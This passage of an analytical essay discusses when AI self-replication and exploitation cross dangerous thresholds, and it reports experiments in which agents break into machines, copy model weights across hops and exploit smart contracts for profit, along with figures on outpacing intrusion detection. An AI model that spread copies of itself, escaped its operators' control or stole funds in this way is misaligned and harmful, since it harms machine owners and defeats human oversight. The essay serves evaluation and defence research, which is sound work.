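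Whether R exceeds 1 depends on both the model and m, the number of attempts each copy gets. With 2 to 6 attempts, Opus 4.6 is the first of the three models with R above 1. With 7 to 18 attempts it is Opus 4.5, and with 19 or more it is Opus 4. Replication also requires the agent to attempt it. Palisade's researchers told their agents to copy a model, whereas the AI Security Institute wrote in its 2025 trends report that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

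### When an attack starts to pay

Money creates a similar threshold, because an attack becomes profitable when the expected cost per success falls below the return. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the weakness. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with ten million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals have had little reason to attack small programs. If AI steadily lowers the cost, the owners of a small program may notice no change until attacking it becomes profitable.

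Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and found one agent that roughly broke even. In October 2025, they ran GPT-5 in a simulation, once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known weaknesses. The runs cost $3,476 and produced two working exploits worth $3,694.

The success rate was 0.07%, which most benchmarks would record as zero. But each run cost $1.22 and each exploit earned $1,847, so a rate of 0.066% was enough to break even. The average profit was $109 per exploit, and costs 7% higher would have turned it into a loss. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations. If costs had been 70% lower, the average profit would have been about twelve times as high.

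Two successes are too few to show whether the agent was really profitable. One exploit was worth about $2,500, and without it the scan would have lost about $2,300.

If an agent spent its earnings on more runs, its break-even point would also be a branching threshold. One success in this experiment would pay for about 1,500 more runs. Each run succeeds 0.07% of the time, so those runs would produce 1.06 more successes on average, which puts R just above 1. Even with an endless supply of similar contracts, an agent that started with $1,847 would eventually run out of money about 88% of the time.

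Revenue can also jump because of a single rich target. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million from 12 smart contracts, $15 million more than the next-best model. Much of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview exploited all 12. In a real attack, victims would lose that extra money, but the gap is weak evidence that the model's skill changed abruptly.

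### What happened when copies made copies

Air and colleagues tested whether a copy could make another copy. After a successful run, they saved the target machine as the agent had left it, then directed the new copy at a different target. The table excludes refusals and shows three such hops by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which copied its own weights.

| | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
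| Gained full control of the target | 64% (30/47) | 94% (107/114) | 96% (90/94) |
| Then copied the weights | 30% (9/30) | 21% (22/107) | 18% (16/90) |
| Then produced a working copy | 100% (9/9) | 45% (10/22) | 38% (6/16) |
| Whole hop | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| R with five attempts | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The copies had the same weights as the original and broke in more often, but they were worse at installing the next copy. They may have inherited a poorer set-up, or the new targets may have been harder to install on. The scoring may also have contributed, because the last milestone in chain runs included launching the agent for the next hop. Running the original and its copies against the same target, with the same last milestone, would separate these explanations.

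Opus 4.6's R of 4 counts copies of Qwen, because Opus installed Qwen rather than itself. With five attempts, an Opus agent would leave about four Qwen copies. At these rates, each copy would have an R below 1 on any of these targets, so replication would eventually stop.

An R below 1 at five attempts isn't very reassuring, however, because at a 6% success rate, 16 attempts are enough to bring R above 1. Air and colleagues say that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts would take 8 to 16 hours if failures take as long as successes. That is much less than the median of ten days they cite for companies to detect an intrusion.

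In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It completed the three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes from a single prompt. This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed. At the model's single-hop success rate of 33%, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The demonstration also can't show that R is above 1, because each hop produced only one copy.

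### Harder targets, active defenders and scarce machines

All the targets in Palisade's chain were weak and undefended, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Real targets can be much harder. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the best agent exploited 61.1% of a benchmark's selected smart-contract tasks, but that five agents produced no profitable exploit in any of 22 real incidents. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in tests by Xiao and colleagues, exploiting 13 of 20 real incidents, although they counted the best of eight attempts.

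Suppose an agent succeeds 81% of the time against weak machines and 1% against hardened ones, and nine machines in ten are hardened. If it picks targets at random, its average success rate is 9%, and five attempts give an R of 0.45. If it learns to recognise weak machines in advance, R rises to about 4, even if the agent gets no better at breaking in or copying itself. Differences between networks would make the overall rise in danger more gradual, because R would pass 1 on neglected networks long before it passed 1 on well-run ones.

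Defenders raise the threshold by reducing the number of attempts each agent makes. If they stop an agent with probability d after each attempt, it makes 1/d attempts on average, so R = p/d. The number of agents can then grow only if an attempt is more likely to succeed than to get the agent stopped.

Sellke and colleagues proposed limiting how many different addresses each machine can contact over several weeks, a defence that needs no detection. A limit of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of keeping Code Red to fewer than 360 machines, without much inconvenience to ordinary users. Against an agent that picks its targets and succeeds 6% of the time, the limit would have to be about 17 addresses, which would be far less practical.

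Defenders can also patch machines after an outbreak begins, which lowers p and may bring R back below 1. Whether they act in time depends on how fast the worm spreads. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. The AI worm tested by Guan and colleagues took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network with no active defences, though they expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

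Only a small share of internet-connected servers have processors that can run a copy. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they didn't test this. If each copy can find only one suitable machine, R can't exceed 1, however skilled the agent is.

Even when R starts above 1, it falls as copies occupy the machines. If all machines are equally vulnerable and copies pick them at random, an initial R of 4 falls to 1 once copies occupy three quarters of them. In Guan and colleagues' test, the number of copies grew roughly linearly, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but different copies retried the difficult machines, and the worm reached a seventh generation in two of the 15 trials.

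### When more agents are enough

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe how danger could rise suddenly even if the model doesn't improve. Adding more agents doesn't change R if they work independently, but if they share discoveries and divide up the work, a larger group may succeed more often. A small group would then shrink while a large group of the same agents grew. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who studied how animals benefit from living in groups.

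In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts to add members but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by a relative 2.4%. The group starts to grow at about 463 agents, so a test with 16 would be falsely reassuring. This threshold depends heavily on the benefit of cooperation. Doubling the exponent for this benefit lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400.

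This is a theoretical model, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current group of agents is near such a threshold. They assume that each success adds members in proportion to the group's size, and that larger groups are no easier to detect. But there is a gap in testing. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published multi-agent results on cyber-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

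### Real thresholds and scoring artefacts

Regrading the same runs moves or removes a jump that comes from the scoring, but a real threshold moves only if the agents or their surroundings change.

| Apparent threshold | Real or artefact? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A score passes a 50% pass mark | Artefact, unless something happens at 50% | The success rate, with its uncertainty |
| End-to-end success leaves zero | Real if only a finished result does harm | Milestones, and the harm done at each |
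| R passes 1 | Real, but m and p vary between networks | New copies per copy, over several generations |
| An attack starts to pay | Real, but prices and returns change | Total cost and total return, including failures |
| A group becomes large enough to grow | Real if cooperation helps enough | Success and loss rates at several group sizes |

Testers can check separately whether the agents' skill also jumped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing strict scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. If these measures all rise steadily while R passes 1, the skill improved gradually even though the danger began at a threshold.

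To measure R directly, testers would have to let copies choose their own targets on an isolated network with realistic monitoring, then count how many working copies each one makes before defenders stop it. They would need to report attempts and success rates separately, because better monitoring can reduce attempts even if the model's skill stays the same. They would also need to follow the copies for several generations, since Palisade's rate was 19% at the first hop but only 6% at the third.
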